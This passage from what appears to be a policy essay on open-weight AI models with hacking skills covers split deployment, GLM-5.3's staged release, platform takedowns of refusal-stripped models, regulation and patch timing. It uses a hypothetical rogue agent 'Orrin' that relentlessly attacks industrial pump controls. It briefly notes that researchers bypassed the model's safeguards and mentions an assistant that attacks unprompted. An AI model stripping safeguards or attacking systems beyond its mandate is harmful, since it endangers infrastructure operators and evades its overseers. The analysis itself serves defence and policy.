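A developer can publish the finished model and keep the base version private. Most of the large Chinese developers already do this, but it hardly affects Orrin, whose summoner would usually prefer a stripped model. Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads of the finished GLM-5.3 in a month. Withholding base versions also hinders researchers, who use them to find out which habits post-training created. Several of the experiments on characters compared a base model with its finished version.

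Keeping back part of the finished model would do more. Casper describes split deployment, in which the developer publishes some of a model's layers and runs the rest on its own servers. Generating each token requires all the layers, so Orrin couldn't write a word without the developer's cooperation. The developer could refuse to serve him or cut him off in the middle of a job. Of all these measures, this is the only one that could stop a summoned maximizer once he is running. Casper says researchers still have to make split deployment secure, efficient and competitive. It would also take away much of what people like about open weights. Hugging Face, for example, would have had to depend on an outside company to investigate its break-in.

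### Two weeks for GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, and published the weights on August 28, after tests with its security partners. Axios reported that Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs, and that the company says its models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity.

OpenAI and Anthropic chose a lasting restriction instead, requiring organizations to register before using their strongest hacking models. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would likely "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but OpenAI's own agents had just demonstrated the problem at Hugging Face.

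The delay gave defenders a chance to repair some flaws before attackers had the model. It didn't make the model's refusals last, since Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards with simple techniques. A single delay also couldn't deal with new flaws that keep appearing, such as those GLM-5.3 exploited in Firefox from mid-September.

AISI estimates the defenders' head start at four to seven months, so two more weeks lengthen it by 7% to 12%. The delay slows Orrin a little, and Z.ai acknowledged that it would have no control over him afterwards.

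Tse and colleagues would make such caution routine. Their framework sorts models into green, yellow and red zones. A developer can publish a green model in full, should release a yellow one in stages or only to approved users, and should hold back a red one. They also argue that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because nobody can monitor its users. Their example of a staged release is GLM-5.3, from Z.ai, whose staff helped write the framework. It is harder to say what a developer would do with a red model if a rival had already published something similar.

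### The sites that host the files

Most people get their models from a few hosting platforms, which can slow a model's spread but can't recall it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes ways to mark a model's weights or trace its ancestry, so an investigator could tell which release a copy came from. A determined person could get around these methods, and the main barrier to using them is getting the platforms to build them in.

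A summoner's access to stripped models currently depends on the company he uses. Hugging Face openly hosts thousands of them, OpenRouter had almost none in late 2025, and the start-up that rents out a stripped GLM-5.3 blocks only a few subjects.

A site could sensibly limit takedowns to stripped copies of the few models that do well on hacking tests, and leave up the many stripped models that are too small to do much harm. A licence that forbids some uses might help by giving the host a clear reason to remove a copy, though a criminal who already has the files will ignore it. GLM-5.2 came with the permissive MIT licence, but its successor did not, according to the German site KIberblick's article on *GLM-5.3*.

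Such a rule would turn away pranksters and curious people. A gang could strip the refusal training from the official model, so the rule would only delay them briefly.

### Washington and Beijing

American officials have mostly looked for ways to discourage businesses from using Chinese models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) describes procurement limits and security warnings as alternatives to a ban. In 2025 the Commerce Department also considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, which would have required Americans to get a licence to access their technology. By November 2026 the administration was discussing a milder rule that would make companies such as Airbnb, which uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service, disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites, according to *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026).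 It wasn't clear whether the plan had much support.

None of this is aimed at Orrin. His summoner won't bid for a government contract or post a notice on a website, and may not live in the United States.

Controls on publishing weights would come closer, but they face legal and political obstacles. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, writes that it is unclear whether weights count as speech, and wants any licensing system to include free speech protections either way. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, thinks export controls can still work if they apply at the right chokepoints, since developers lose control of the weights once they publish them. Chow (2026), in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models*, reported on an open letter from American technology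 companies warning that restrictions could drive more users to Chinese systems.

That last objection has some force, because the most capable free models in the hacking tests are Chinese. An American licence requirement wouldn't have delayed GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. Beijing has more direct influence over these developers. Tse and colleagues report that TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, recommends that developers and open-source communities work together to disclose risks, define prohibited uses and clarify who is responsible for security. These recommendations leave the decision to publish with the developer.

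There is no common test for that decision either. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for safety testing in 2025, while DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without comparable evaluations. They propose stricter conditions for more capable models, with some weights available only to verified users. This could slow the next Orrin considerably if both the US and Chinese governments required it, but if only one did, his summoner would download the other country's model.

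### Repairing things before free models catch up

Defenders can also use the capability lag to repair what a free model will soon be able to attack. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in a salt works' pump controls, and the works needs *T* months to fix it. If a free model can find the same flaw after *L* months, the works is exposed for

*T* − *L*

months, or not at all if *T* is smaller. With a *T* of nine and an *L* of five, the pumps are exposed for four months. Delaying the free model's weights by two weeks cuts that to three and a half. Halving the repair time removes the exposure altogether. It is also something the works can do for itself, without persuading a developer in another country to wait.

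The same reasoning applies outside computing. Özcan and colleagues want stronger security standards for infrastructure such as energy grids, and closer screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A company that screens its orders can catch a dangerous one whether the customer got the idea from a model stripped of its refusals, a closed model tricked into answering, or a textbook. Tse and colleagues account for such safeguards in their thresholds, so a release could be acceptable in a society that has prepared for it but not in one that hasn't.

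Repairs limit the damage Orrin can do, and they work equally well against an assistant that starts attacking pumps without being asked. They don't stop Orrin from trying. A human thief may give up after a few locked doors, but an agent that never has enough salt will keep going on to the next works. The harm he does then depends more on how long the slowest works take to repair their pumps than on the average repair time.
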